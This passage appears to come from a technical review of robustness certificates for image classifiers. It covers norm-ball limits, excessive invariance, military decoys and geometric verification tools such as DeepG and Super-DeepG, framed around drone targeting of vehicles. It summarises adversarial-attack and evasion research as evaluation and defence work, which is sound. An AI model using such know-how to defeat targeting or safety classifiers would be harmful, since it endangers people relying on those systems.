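The norm ball is also meant to describe what an attacker can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by up to a fixed distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and could not find a convincing one.

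Real attackers don't always need to keep their changes small. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

Gilmer and colleagues propose classifying attackers by what they have to preserve. A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that still does its damage. Similarly, a tank crew needs a vehicle that can drive and shoot, but the vehicle does not have to resemble an earlier photograph. Often there is no earlier photograph, so the distance that a norm ball limits is undefined.

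They also reject simply increasing the radius, because images at the same distance from the original can look almost identical to it or obviously different. Even a one-pixel shift is a large change in any of the usual norms, they note. They write that a stop-sign classifier which gains robustness to invisible changes but gets worse on ordinary signs "does not seem obviously desirable".

This criticism applies to research that claims to improve security. It does not address whether training against small changes has other benefits, as defenders of norm balls argue it does.

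### Is norm robustness a foundation for other robustness?

Mangal and colleagues call norm robustness the "bedrock" of robustness to other changes and support this with one claim about methods and another about how networks behave.

Verification methods built for norm balls can be adapted to rotation. Rotating an image by up to five degrees produces a set of images that is not a norm ball in pixel space, but the angle lies in an interval, which is a one-dimensional norm ball. A verifier can bound each pixel value as a function of the angle and then use linear relaxation as before. Durand and colleagues adapted an existing verifier in this way for camera movements. The pixel certificate itself does not carry over, so a supplier who has one still needs a separate proof for rotation, which a later section covers.

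The claim about behaviour is that networks trained to resist small pixel changes also resist other changes. The evidence is strongest for random noise. Ford and colleagues start from a flat boundary, as in the argument for randomized smoothing. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at a standard deviation of 0.1, the nearest misclassified image is only about 0.23 away in L2, while a typical noisy copy of the tank image is 38.8 away. Moving the boundary further from the image reduces errors on both adversarial and random changes. Ford and colleagues found that real networks came close to this pattern. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) states that greater L2 robustness provably increases robustness to random noise, but that other corruptions require other tests.

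Ford and colleagues ran such tests in 2019, comparing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. The figures are accuracies averaged over five levels of severity.

| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
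| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy in fog by almost 18 points. This is partly because it also lowers accuracy on nearly clean images. In the lightest fog, the adversarially trained network was about 8 points less accurate than the network without adversarial training. In the heaviest fog, the gap was 32 points (44.2% against 76.6%), so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the whole drop. A likely cause is that fog shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the network has learned to ignore small differences. The higher average would mislead a buyer who expects fog.

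Later evidence is also mixed. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs on 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Designs that resisted norm-bounded attacks better tended to do better on every corruption except contrast. This is encouraging, but comparing designs does not show what adversarial training adds to any one of them.

Photographs from new sources are a harder test than software effects. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) examined whether robustness to attacks and artificial corruptions predicts robustness to photographs from new sources. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, and the paper concluded that making a model more robust to attacks and corruptions generally does not make it more robust to new sources. A military network trained in one region and used in another faces this kind of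 change in its images.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues designed attacks outside the ball that search for the most harmful version of a visible effect. One simulates snow and adjusts the intensity of individual flakes. In the 2023 version of the benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50 network averaged 1.6% accuracy over eight such attacks. Adversarial training raised this to 10.0% with L-infinity changes and 13.9% with L2 changes, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to about 55%.

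So the training helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Compare two newer networks:

| | Trained against L-infinity changes (ConvNeXt-base) | Not trained against attacks (ConvNeXt-V2-large) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under L-infinity attack at 4/255 | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Average over the eight other attacks | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| Snow attack | 30.2% | 4.0% |
| Coloured polygons over the image | 2.5% | 16.1% |

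The networks also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. But it does show that a network with no measurable norm robustness can do nearly as well on average as a norm-robust one, and much better against one attack. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the two kinds of robustness as correlated but distinct. They also found that results under ordinary corruptions tracked results under the random versions of their attacks, while the optimised versions behaved more like norm-bounded attacks. Norm robustness may therefore be a better guide to how a network handles patterns computed by an enemy than to how it handles weather.

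All these experiments used networks whose robustness was measured rather than certified, and few results exist for certified networks. Mao and colleagues, who trained networks for certification, conclude only that certified training "has the potential to improve" performance on unfamiliar data. In 2026, Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks, which researchers use mainly for norm-ball proofs, and found that some were systematically weak to camera movement.

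*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes starting from a generative network that imitates how a natural condition alters images, rather than from a norm ball. It then trains the classifier against the worst versions the network can produce. The classifiers became more robust, even under conditions more severe than those in the training data, and the same generative network worked on new datasets without retraining. These gains come from experiments, so a reviewer who wants a proof still needs a certificate for the condition itself.

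## When the correct answer changes inside the certified ball: decoys and faint targets

Most changes in the field are too large to fit inside a norm ball, but some that do fit change the correct answer. A distant vehicle may differ from the ground behind it by only a few brightness steps. If the ball around its image also contains the image of the empty ground, a certificate proves that the network gives both images the same label.

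### Why one of the two answers must be wrong

Suppose that three things are true:

1. Objects A and B belong to different classes.
2. Their images differ by no more than the radius r.
3. A sound verifier has certified the network at A's image with radius r.

B's image then lies inside the certified ball, so the network gives it the same label as A's. Since the objects belong to different classes, that label is wrong for at least one of them. The certificate still holds, because it only guarantees that the label is constant within the ball.

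If the verifier has certified both images, the conclusion holds even when they are 2r apart. Their average lies within r of each, so it must have both A's label and B's label, and the two labels must be the same. This is why the theorem of Mangal and colleagues about accuracy under attack assumes that different classes lie at least two radii apart.

If a network labels both A and B correctly, no sound verifier can certify it at A's image with radius r, however well the network was trained, so a failed certificate is the right result.

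### Handwritten digits that people read differently

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses "excessive invariance" to mean that a network keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. One example is a digit-reading network that uses the thresholding described earlier, with the cut-off at 0.5. An image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical after thresholding, so the network must give them the same label.

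*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the same researchers' earlier work. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training digits of other classes, shifting and rotating them slightly, for the closest match. It then moved the test digit towards that match as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

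| Change to the digit | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% | not reported |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had certified as 87% accurate at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. Of the 100 images the program had made at this radius, the network gave 96 their original test label, but its answer matched what people saw in only 63. It matched what people saw in 12% of the hand-made images. They write that the proof was mathematically correct, but that the network was not 87% accurate under changes of that size.

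It is less certain whether robust training makes this fault worse. In the 2019 experiments, an ordinary network also disagreed with people on every L-infinity image that they had relabelled. In the 2020 experiments, a different ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of such images at a radius of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at several radii and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

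These networks still score well on ordinary tests because the test digits are centred and straightened, so few ambiguous shapes occur. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps predict an 8 in this collection, although it is of little use for handwriting in general. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images brought the networks closer to human judgement, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

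The digit experiments used radii about ten times as large as 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem at 8/255. They attacked their most robust network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and it misclassified 2,629. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then tried to label those images. Under the study's rules, 727 no longer showed the original object clearly enough to count as valid. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had made the picture look like something else.

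This network was adversarially trained, not certified, and it changed its answer on these images. But a certificate covering them would have guaranteed an answer that people reject. The study had few raters, and its images are only 32 pixels wide. Still, image size does not explain all the errors, because the raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones.

### How far apart the classes are

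Mangal and colleagues support their assumption about distances with measurements from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). For every test image in four collections, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest of these L-infinity distances for each collection.

| Images | Usual radius in experiments | Smallest distance to another class |
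|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

All these distances are more than twice the usual radius. Among the training images, the only exceptions were a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In other kinds of data, examples with different labels can be closer together. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels.

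The theorem also assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout each ball, which distances between collected images do not establish. The test digits barely satisfy the distance condition at a radius of 0.4, where two radii are 0.8, yet people saw a different digit in 88% of the hand-made images at that radius. CIFAR-10 photographs easily satisfy the condition at 8/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues still found hundreds of images that no longer showed the original object.

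Distances between military photographs would probably also be reassuringly large, but mostly because of differences in background and framing. Shifting the tank image by one pixel changes some pixel values by far more than 16/255, twice the 8/255 radius. Comparing an image with a copy in which only the target has changed is more informative.

### A faint vehicle, an emblem and a decoy

The table shows this comparison for three invented cases in the 224 by 224 image. The vehicle and the decoy each cover 40 by 20 pixels (2,400 values), and the emblem covers 3 by 3 pixels (27 values).

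| Only the target changes | L-infinity | L2 | Within L-infinity 8/255? | Within L2 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle five brightness steps darker than the ground disappears | 5/255 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Protective emblem disappears, each value changing by 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.6 | no | yes |
| Decoy replaces the vehicle, each value changing by ten steps | 10/255 | 1.9 | no | yes |

If a verifier certifies the image of the faint vehicle at 8/255, the network must also report a vehicle on the empty ground, and if it certifies the image of the empty ground at that radius, the network must miss the vehicle. This example assumes plain ground, but on textured ground the same thing would happen only if the vehicle closely matched the pattern at every pixel.

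Haze can turn an obvious target into a faint one. By the formula in the previous section, the contrast between a target and its background is proportional to the fraction of light that gets through. The tank's hull and the sand behind it differ by 0.5, so if only 6% of the light gets through, the contrast is 0.03, just below 8/255.

Whether a certificate covers removing the emblem depends on the norm and the radius. An L-infinity certificate at 8/255 does not cover it, so the network can still label a marked ambulance differently from the same vehicle without the emblem. An L2 certificate with a radius of 3 does cover it, so the network must give both the same label. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 would not cover removing even a one-pixel emblem of this contrast.

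Tramèr and colleagues note that the L2 problem must arise in any image collection that contains small objects, because a small change is enough to hide them. Their own examples contain larger objects, which needed larger changes. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, well beyond a radius of 3. The problem is therefore worst for distant targets and small markings.

The decoy in the table stands exactly where the vehicle stood. A decoy beside the vehicle has different ground behind it, so its image will usually lie far outside the vehicle's ball, where the argument about nearby images does not apply. The network may still label the decoy "tank", and a verifier may certify that wrong label as stable. Certified accuracy will reflect such errors only if the test set contains correctly labelled decoys.

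If a decoy is indistinguishable from a tank at the camera's resolution, the correct label depends on something the image does not show. When half the tank-like objects in an area are perfect decoys, no classifier can, on average, label more than half of them correctly from the image alone. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is called the Bayes error.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) applies this idea to certificates. Requiring the same label throughout a ball makes overlapping classes overlap more, so the highest possible certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. Zhang and Sun estimate a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10, when the best published result was 62.84%. Yang and colleagues reached a seemingly conflicting conclusion, that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle, after measuring distances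 and finding CIFAR-10 classes well separated. They took each image's label as certain, whereas Zhang and Sun allow for the kind of uncertainty that decoys are made to produce, where the correct label is itself unclear, as in a photograph that could show a cat or the back of a dog.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Decoys are common enough in Ukraine that a realistic test set would need to include them. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026), an article in the German newspaper taz, reports that Russia has imported, mostly from China, about €110 million worth of goods listed as aircraft, tanks, artillery and other weapons. The customs code indicates that they were made of plastic sheeting. These full-size inflatables can imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and are meant to attract Ukrainian drones.

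Some decoys stand close to the equipment they protect. Defense Express's *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* (2026) describes dummy weapons left in plain view near real ones that are much better hidden. UNN's news report *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026) describes false firing positions with mannequins, intended to distract drones that use machine vision.

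There is much less public evidence about how recognition software responds. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026), who fought at Pokrovsk and later founded a decoy company, argues that deception should now target automated classifiers as well as commanders, but he says that the effect on classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result". He expects that a new imitation may succeed at first, and that a system trained on confirmed examples will then recognise it. In his best-documented case, Russia sends cheap unarmed drones with lenses that make them look like armed ones on radar. According to media reports, these drones make up half of some attacks.

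If Maurin is right about retraining, suppliers will have to update their networks as decoys change. Each update would also require new certificates.

### Choosing a radius for each class or image

One reply to the argument is that the radius need not be the same everywhere. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others, and they doubted that a single radius could suit a whole dataset. Tramèr and colleagues define the relevant limit for an image x as

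ε*(x) = the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct class.

A certificate with a radius below ε*(x) cannot cover an image of another class. Choosing the radius this way therefore removes the contradiction.

Limiting the radius to ε*(x) weakens the guarantee for difficult targets. For the faint vehicle, ε*(x) is at most 5/255, and for a nearly perfect decoy it is close to zero. A smaller ball also leaves out many harmless changes on which the network may still fail. Replacing the norm with a better measure of distance would be difficult, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If images of the same class were always closer to each other than to images of other classes, a new image could be classified by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

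Nobody can calculate ε*(x) exactly, but testers can find an upper limit by painting the target or emblem out of a test image and measuring the change. If the certified radius is larger than this limit, the network gives the same answer with and without the target. Lipschitz methods and randomized smoothing are convenient for this check because they produce a radius for each image.

Choosing radii in the field is harder because the system does not know the true class. A radius for each class would have to depend on the network's answer, so if the network mistook an ambulance for a truck, the system would use the truck's radius. Distances between classes are also a poor guide to the best radius for training. On CIFAR-10, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found the highest overall accuracy at less than a fifth of the radius those distances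 suggested.

### Discounting counterexamples that an expert would accept

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues address the opposite error, in which a verifier counts a network's changed answer as a failure even though the change in the image justifies it. They argue that a network is not wrong to answer "6" when an altered 0 now also looks like a 6. They propose discounting a counterexample when a domain expert would accept the network's new label.

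Experts cannot inspect thousands of images, so Afzal and colleagues mostly replaced the experts with a vote of other networks, accepting any label that about 30% of those networks chose. They applied this vote to counterexamples from α,β-CROWN and checked the results by hand for one digit network and one CIFAR-10 network.

| Network | Counterexamples | Discounted by the vote | Discounted by hand |
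|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The hand-checked figures come from the paper's counts, although its text gives 12.86% for the digits. Most counterexamples were therefore real errors, even by this more lenient standard. Afzal and colleagues also changed the property so that the network could return any label the vote had accepted for the original image. This raised the number of certified digits from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000.

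The proposal makes robustness checks fairer to the network, but it doesn't detect excessive invariance. A network that gives the same answer throughout a ball produces no counterexample to review. If an expert accepts both "truck" and "ambulance" for a blurred vehicle, a network that answers "truck" throughout the ball also passes the revised test, even if the ball includes images in which the ambulance emblem is visible.

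## Certificates for rotation, scale and viewpoint

When a drone tilts, the tank in its image tilts too, but the correct label is still "tank". The tilted image lies far outside any norm ball that a verifier can handle. Rotating the 224 by 224 image by 5 degrees about its centre moves the pixels at the middle of each side by about ten pixels, and a shift of one pixel was already too large. A geometric certificate instead covers a range of angles, sizes or camera positions.

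### Why rotated images do not form a norm ball

Each rotated version of the tank image depends only on the angle, so as the angle goes from −5 to 5 degrees, the image traces a curve through the space of 150,528 dimensions. A norm ball has a different shape, because it contains the average of any two of its members. If it contains the upright tank and the tilted tank, it also contains their average, a double exposure with two gun barrels that no rotation produces.

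The certificate therefore makes its claim about the angle:

for every angle θ from −5° to 5°, F(x rotated by θ) = F(x).

To prove this, a verifier must account for how each pixel value depends on θ. Software rotates a picture by tracing each new pixel back to a point in the original. That point usually lies between pixels, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the four nearest pixels and gives closer ones more weight. At an angle of 1 degree, for example, a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre comes from a point about 1.75 rows away. Its new value is roughly a quarter of the value one row away plus three quarters of the value two rows away. If the first pixel shows the hull (0.2) and the second shows sand (0.7), the result is about 0.57.

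As the angle changes, the pixel's value follows a bumpy curve from hull to edge to sand, and every other pixel follows its own curve. Linear relaxation requires linear bounds, so the main problem is to enclose these curves tightly between straight lines.

### How DeepG encloses each pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepG, a program that finds a lower and an upper line for every pixel such that the pixel's value always stays between them. The paper's worked example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the digit rotates by 0 to 45 degrees.

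DeepG first chooses random angles and calculates the pixel's value at each. It then finds the line that stays at or below all these values and is as close to them as possible on average. In the example, that line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians.

| Angle φ | Pixel value | Fitted line | Line after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (6°) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 (11°) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
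| 0.4 (23°) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 (29°) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 (40°) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The fitted line is not yet a valid bound, because DeepG has checked it at only five angles. At angle zero the line gives 1.07, although no pixel can be brighter than 1.

DeepG therefore works out how far the line could be wrong between the sampled angles. The gap between the pixel's value and the line can change only so fast as the angle changes. If L is an upper limit on that rate, and w is the width of a small range of angles, then

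gap anywhere in the range ≥ gap at its middle − L × w / 2.

This is the Lipschitz argument from the norm-ball proofs, applied to one pixel instead of a whole network. Where the result is too uncertain, DeepG cuts the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation. In the example, it finds that the line is too high by at most 0.10. Lowering the line by that amount gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. DeepG finds the upper line the same way.

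DeepG then passes the lines for all the pixels to an ordinary verifier, which propagates them through the network by linear relaxation. Because the lines still depend on the angle, the verifier keeps some of the information that all the pixels rotate together. In practice, the user splits a wide range such as ±10 degrees into smaller ranges, and the certificate holds if the verifier succeeds on every one.

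Many more images can be certified when the bounds on pixel values depend on the rotation angle. Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG, which uses such bounds, with a method that records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. For rotations of CIFAR-10 photographs within 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images that the network had classified correctly, and the simpler method certified 28.4%. Random rotations made the network fail on another 10.8%, which left 1.4% neither certified nor shown to fail.

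The result was much weaker when several things changed at once. For rotations within 1 degree, combined with changes of up to 1% in size and contrast and a very slight change in brightness, DeepG certified 54.4% of the correctly classified images. Random trials found errors on another 3.8%, so more than 40% were neither certified nor shown to fail. A drone's movement changes the image in all these ways at once, and by larger amounts.

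### Training for small pixel changes is not enough

The same researchers tested how training affects certificates for movement. They trained a digit network in several ways, then shifted the digits by up to 2 pixels in each direction.

| Training | Random shifts found an error | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial, with small pixel changes | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| With shifted digits | 4.0% | 46.5% |
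| Both | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Adversarial training against small pixel changes did little on its own. Training on shifted digits made the network resist shifts, and adding adversarial training made this resistance easier to prove. The lines that bound each pixel's value leave some slack, which acts like pixel noise during verification, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify. This gives only limited support to the claim by Mangal and colleagues that norm robustness is a "bedrock" for other kinds, because the network still had to learn to resist shifts from shifted images.

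### Super-DeepG and the current results

DeepG's main drawback was that it was slow. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightened the bounds by using several joined line segments for each pixel instead of a single line, but this required even more computation.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reorganised DeepG to run on a graphics processor. The researchers work at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and want to verify networks that find runways during landing. The best fitted line always passes through at least one sampled point, so their program, Super-DeepG, can use a formula to calculate the best line through each point and keep the best of these, without a separate optimisation program.

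Super-DeepG also divides the range of angles into equal parts at the start so it can process all the parts and pixels at the same time. In the CIFAR-10 test, the gap between a pixel and its line could change by up to 22.2 per radian. Dividing each 1-degree piece into about 1,900 parts reduced the resulting uncertainty to about 0.0001.

With the same settings, DeepG took 2,390 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and Super-DeepG took 7.6. Sampling only ten angles cut Super-DeepG's time to 1.9 seconds without reducing the number of certified images. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

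The table shows Super-DeepG's results for rotation. The digit network and the first CIFAR-10 network had learned from rotated images and adversarial examples.

| Images | Range | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ±30° | Trained with rotated images | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | Trained with rotated images | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
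| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | Trained for geometric certificates | 80.5% | 63.1% | 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | No training for rotation | 59% | 18% | 3.73 |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | Trained for geometric certificates | 26.0% | 13.0% | 1.28 |

These certificates are strong on CIFAR-10. The first network classified 74 of 100 test images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 65 of those 74 over a range of 20 degrees. With only 100 images, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence, but the second CIFAR-10 result covers 10,000 images and is almost as high.

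The TinyImageNet results are much weaker. Super-DeepG certified fewer than a third of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly, even though the rotation range was half as wide and was split into pieces of only 0.02 degrees. Special training did not help much. The specially trained network had a lower clean accuracy of 26%, though training may not be the only cause because the two networks also differ in other ways.

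A network's training also determines which tools are useful. An older program called FGV is very fast on networks trained to suit it, and it certified 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images on one such network. On the network without that training, it certified at most 23%, however finely the researchers divided the range.

Scale works the same way, with a size factor in place of the angle. Super-DeepG certified 75 of 100 CIFAR-10 images for changes in size of up to 1%, with a clean accuracy of 79%. On TinyImageNet, it certified 36 of 100 for changes of up to 2%. These ranges are narrow for an approaching drone. When a drone 100 metres from a tank flies 2 metres closer, the tank looks about 2% larger.

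### Randomized smoothing for rotations

Randomized smoothing can also work with rotation angles. The simplest version rotates the image by many random angles, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label.

Suppose the random angles have a standard deviation σ of 10 degrees and 99% of the turned copies receive the label "tank". If two successive rotations were equivalent to one rotation by the sum of their angles, the formula for ordinary smoothing would apply with degrees in place of L2 distance, and the vote could not change within 10 × 2.33, or about 23 degrees. *3DeformRS* (2022) states the general principle that the smoothed prediction stays constant as long as the parameter, such as an angle, changes by less than the certified radius.

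Rotating a digital image by 3 degrees and then by 2 blends its pixels twice, so the result differs slightly from a single 5-degree rotation. A valid proof must also allow for this error.

*TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, therefore certifies rotation indirectly. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, as ordinary smoothing does, and computes a certified L2 radius for the image at each of many sampled angles. It then bounds how much the image can change, in L2 distance, between adjacent sampled angles. If that change stays within the certified radii, the label holds for every angle in the range.

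Smoothing can handle larger images. TSS reported the first rigorous certificates against such transformations on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than those in the Super-DeepG tests. It covers rotation, shifts, scaling, blur, brightness and contrast, and it can combine a transformation with a small L2 change. This is useful because a real photograph of a tilted tank never exactly matches a photograph tilted by software.

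However, the guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the vote, as with ordinary smoothing. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues rejected smoothing because their aviation work requires a deterministic proof, but a weapon reviewer might accept a small, stated chance of error.

The method also works on point clouds, which are sets of 3D positions measured by a laser scanner. *TPC* (2022) achieved 69.2% certified accuracy for any rotation within 10 degrees. Rotating a point cloud moves exact positions, so no pixels need blending. But a scan contains only the surfaces the laser reached, so rotating it does not reveal the far side of a vehicle.

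### From a turned picture to a moving camera

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and co-authors used computer graphics to rotate familiar objects, such as a school bus, into unusual three-dimensional poses. Networks that easily recognised the objects in ordinary poses mislabelled them in 97% of all possible poses. Many of those poses are rare on a road, but a drone's camera often captures vehicles from directions that are uncommon in everyday photographs.

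When a camera rolls, the picture rotates in its own plane, as in the DeepG tests. Pitching the camera up or down, yawing it left or right, or moving it changes the perspective, so parallel tracks may start to converge and near parts may grow faster than distant ones. Rotating and scaling the picture cannot reproduce these changes.

Durand and colleagues, who work at the air-taxi company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, treat camera movement with a homography. This is the exact formula that relates two pictures of the same flat surface:

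H = K × (R − t nᵀ / d) × K⁻¹.

R is the camera's rotation and t its change of position. The flat surface faces in direction n at distance d, and K describes the camera's focal length and image centre. The matrix H maps each point in the picture to its new position. The method then fits linear bounds to each pixel's value and shifts them until they are valid, much as DeepG does, except that the bounds depend on the camera's movement.

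The change of position, t, appears in the formula only as t/d, where d is the distance, so moving 10 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres has the same effect as moving 1 metre at 100 metres. A certificate for "a 1-metre shift" means little unless the supplier also states the distance.

The method assumes a flat scene, known lens distortion and no parallax. Parallax is the apparent movement of near objects against distant ones, and it can make one object hide another. These assumptions suit a road sign or runway markings. If the camera turns without changing position, the translation t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so the scene can have any shape.

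A tank seen by a moving drone does not meet these conditions. Suppose the drone is 100 metres above a tank that is 7 metres long and 2.4 metres high, and the tank spans 150 pixels. The drone flies 10 metres sideways, and its software re-centres the tank. The turret roof is closer to the camera than the ground is, so it shifts about 5 pixels further in the image. A flat-scene proof covers only pictures in which the roof and ground move together, so it does not cover this one.

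### How networks fared against camera movement

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP contest on 100 images from each collection. The table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly and the verifier certified over the whole range.

| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
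| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The networks did best against roll and sideways movement. Under the method's assumptions, roll rotates the picture and sideways movement slants it, and developers often include both effects in training images. Pitch and yaw produce perspective effects that the networks had probably seen less often. A certificate for rotation in the picture plane is therefore poor evidence of robustness to pitch or yaw.

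The zeros for road signs may understate the networks' robustness, because the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases without settling whether the answers were robust. But the same family of networks also did very badly in the norm-ball contest.

Certified robustness also fell quickly as the range grew. For digits under yaw, it was 76% at 1 degree, 57% at 3 degrees, 25% at 5 degrees and 0% from 10 degrees on. Larger movements bend the pixel curves more, which loosens the straight-line bounds. Dividing the range into smaller pieces could recover some of these certificates but would take more computing time.

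The most realistic test used a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible, so that a pilot can decide whether to continue an approach. Durand and colleagues certified this classifier, which had not been trained for robustness, on only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and on 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Aircraft move far more than 10 centimetres between video frames, so the certificate in its present form would almost never apply in flight.

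### Certificates from a scan of the scene

A verifier needs a 3D model to handle scenes that aren't flat. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues used a dense point cloud in which every point has a position and a colour. A program can project these points onto the image plane of a camera at any nearby position to produce the picture that camera would take.

*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of Hu's method. The original, camera-motion smoothing, renders images from many random camera positions and takes a vote among the network's predictions. It works like voting over random rotations, but varies the camera's position and direction instead of a single angle. Its certificates cover only small movements.

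The later version, pixel-wise smoothing, divides the camera's range of motion into small pieces and adds noise to the pixels. An ordinary L2 certificate around one picture can then cover pictures taken from slightly different positions, if they fall within its radius. This avoids creating a new view for every vote.

The pieces have to be very small. In the earlier example of a dark hull against light sand, shifting a full-height edge by one pixel changed the picture by an L2 distance of 13. If values blend smoothly between pixels, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a shift of only about 0.04 pixels, and a radius of 3 covers about 0.23. Ji and colleagues say the later version is more efficient, but that its bounds are still conservative and cover only modest movements.

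### Abstract rendering

A scene can also be stored as a Gaussian splat, a collection of soft coloured blobs in three dimensions. Software learns each blob's position, shape, colour and opacity from photographs taken from many directions. To create a new picture, it projects the blobs onto the camera's image plane and blends their colours, with nearer blobs hiding those behind them. A detailed scene can contain hundreds of thousands of blobs.

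Abstract rendering runs this process for a whole range of camera positions at once. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, replaced every step of the calculation with upper and lower bounds. The result is two images giving the darkest and brightest possible value of each pixel across all the pictures that a camera in the range could take of the modelled scene.

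This is difficult because the order of the blobs can change as the camera moves, so any of several blobs could be the nearest. A simple method allows all of them to be in front at once, which makes the upper bound far too high. Li and colleagues compare the blobs in pairs to determine which one hides the other. In a scene with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound for one red value from 0.653 to 0.575, just above the highest value they found by sampling, 0.574.

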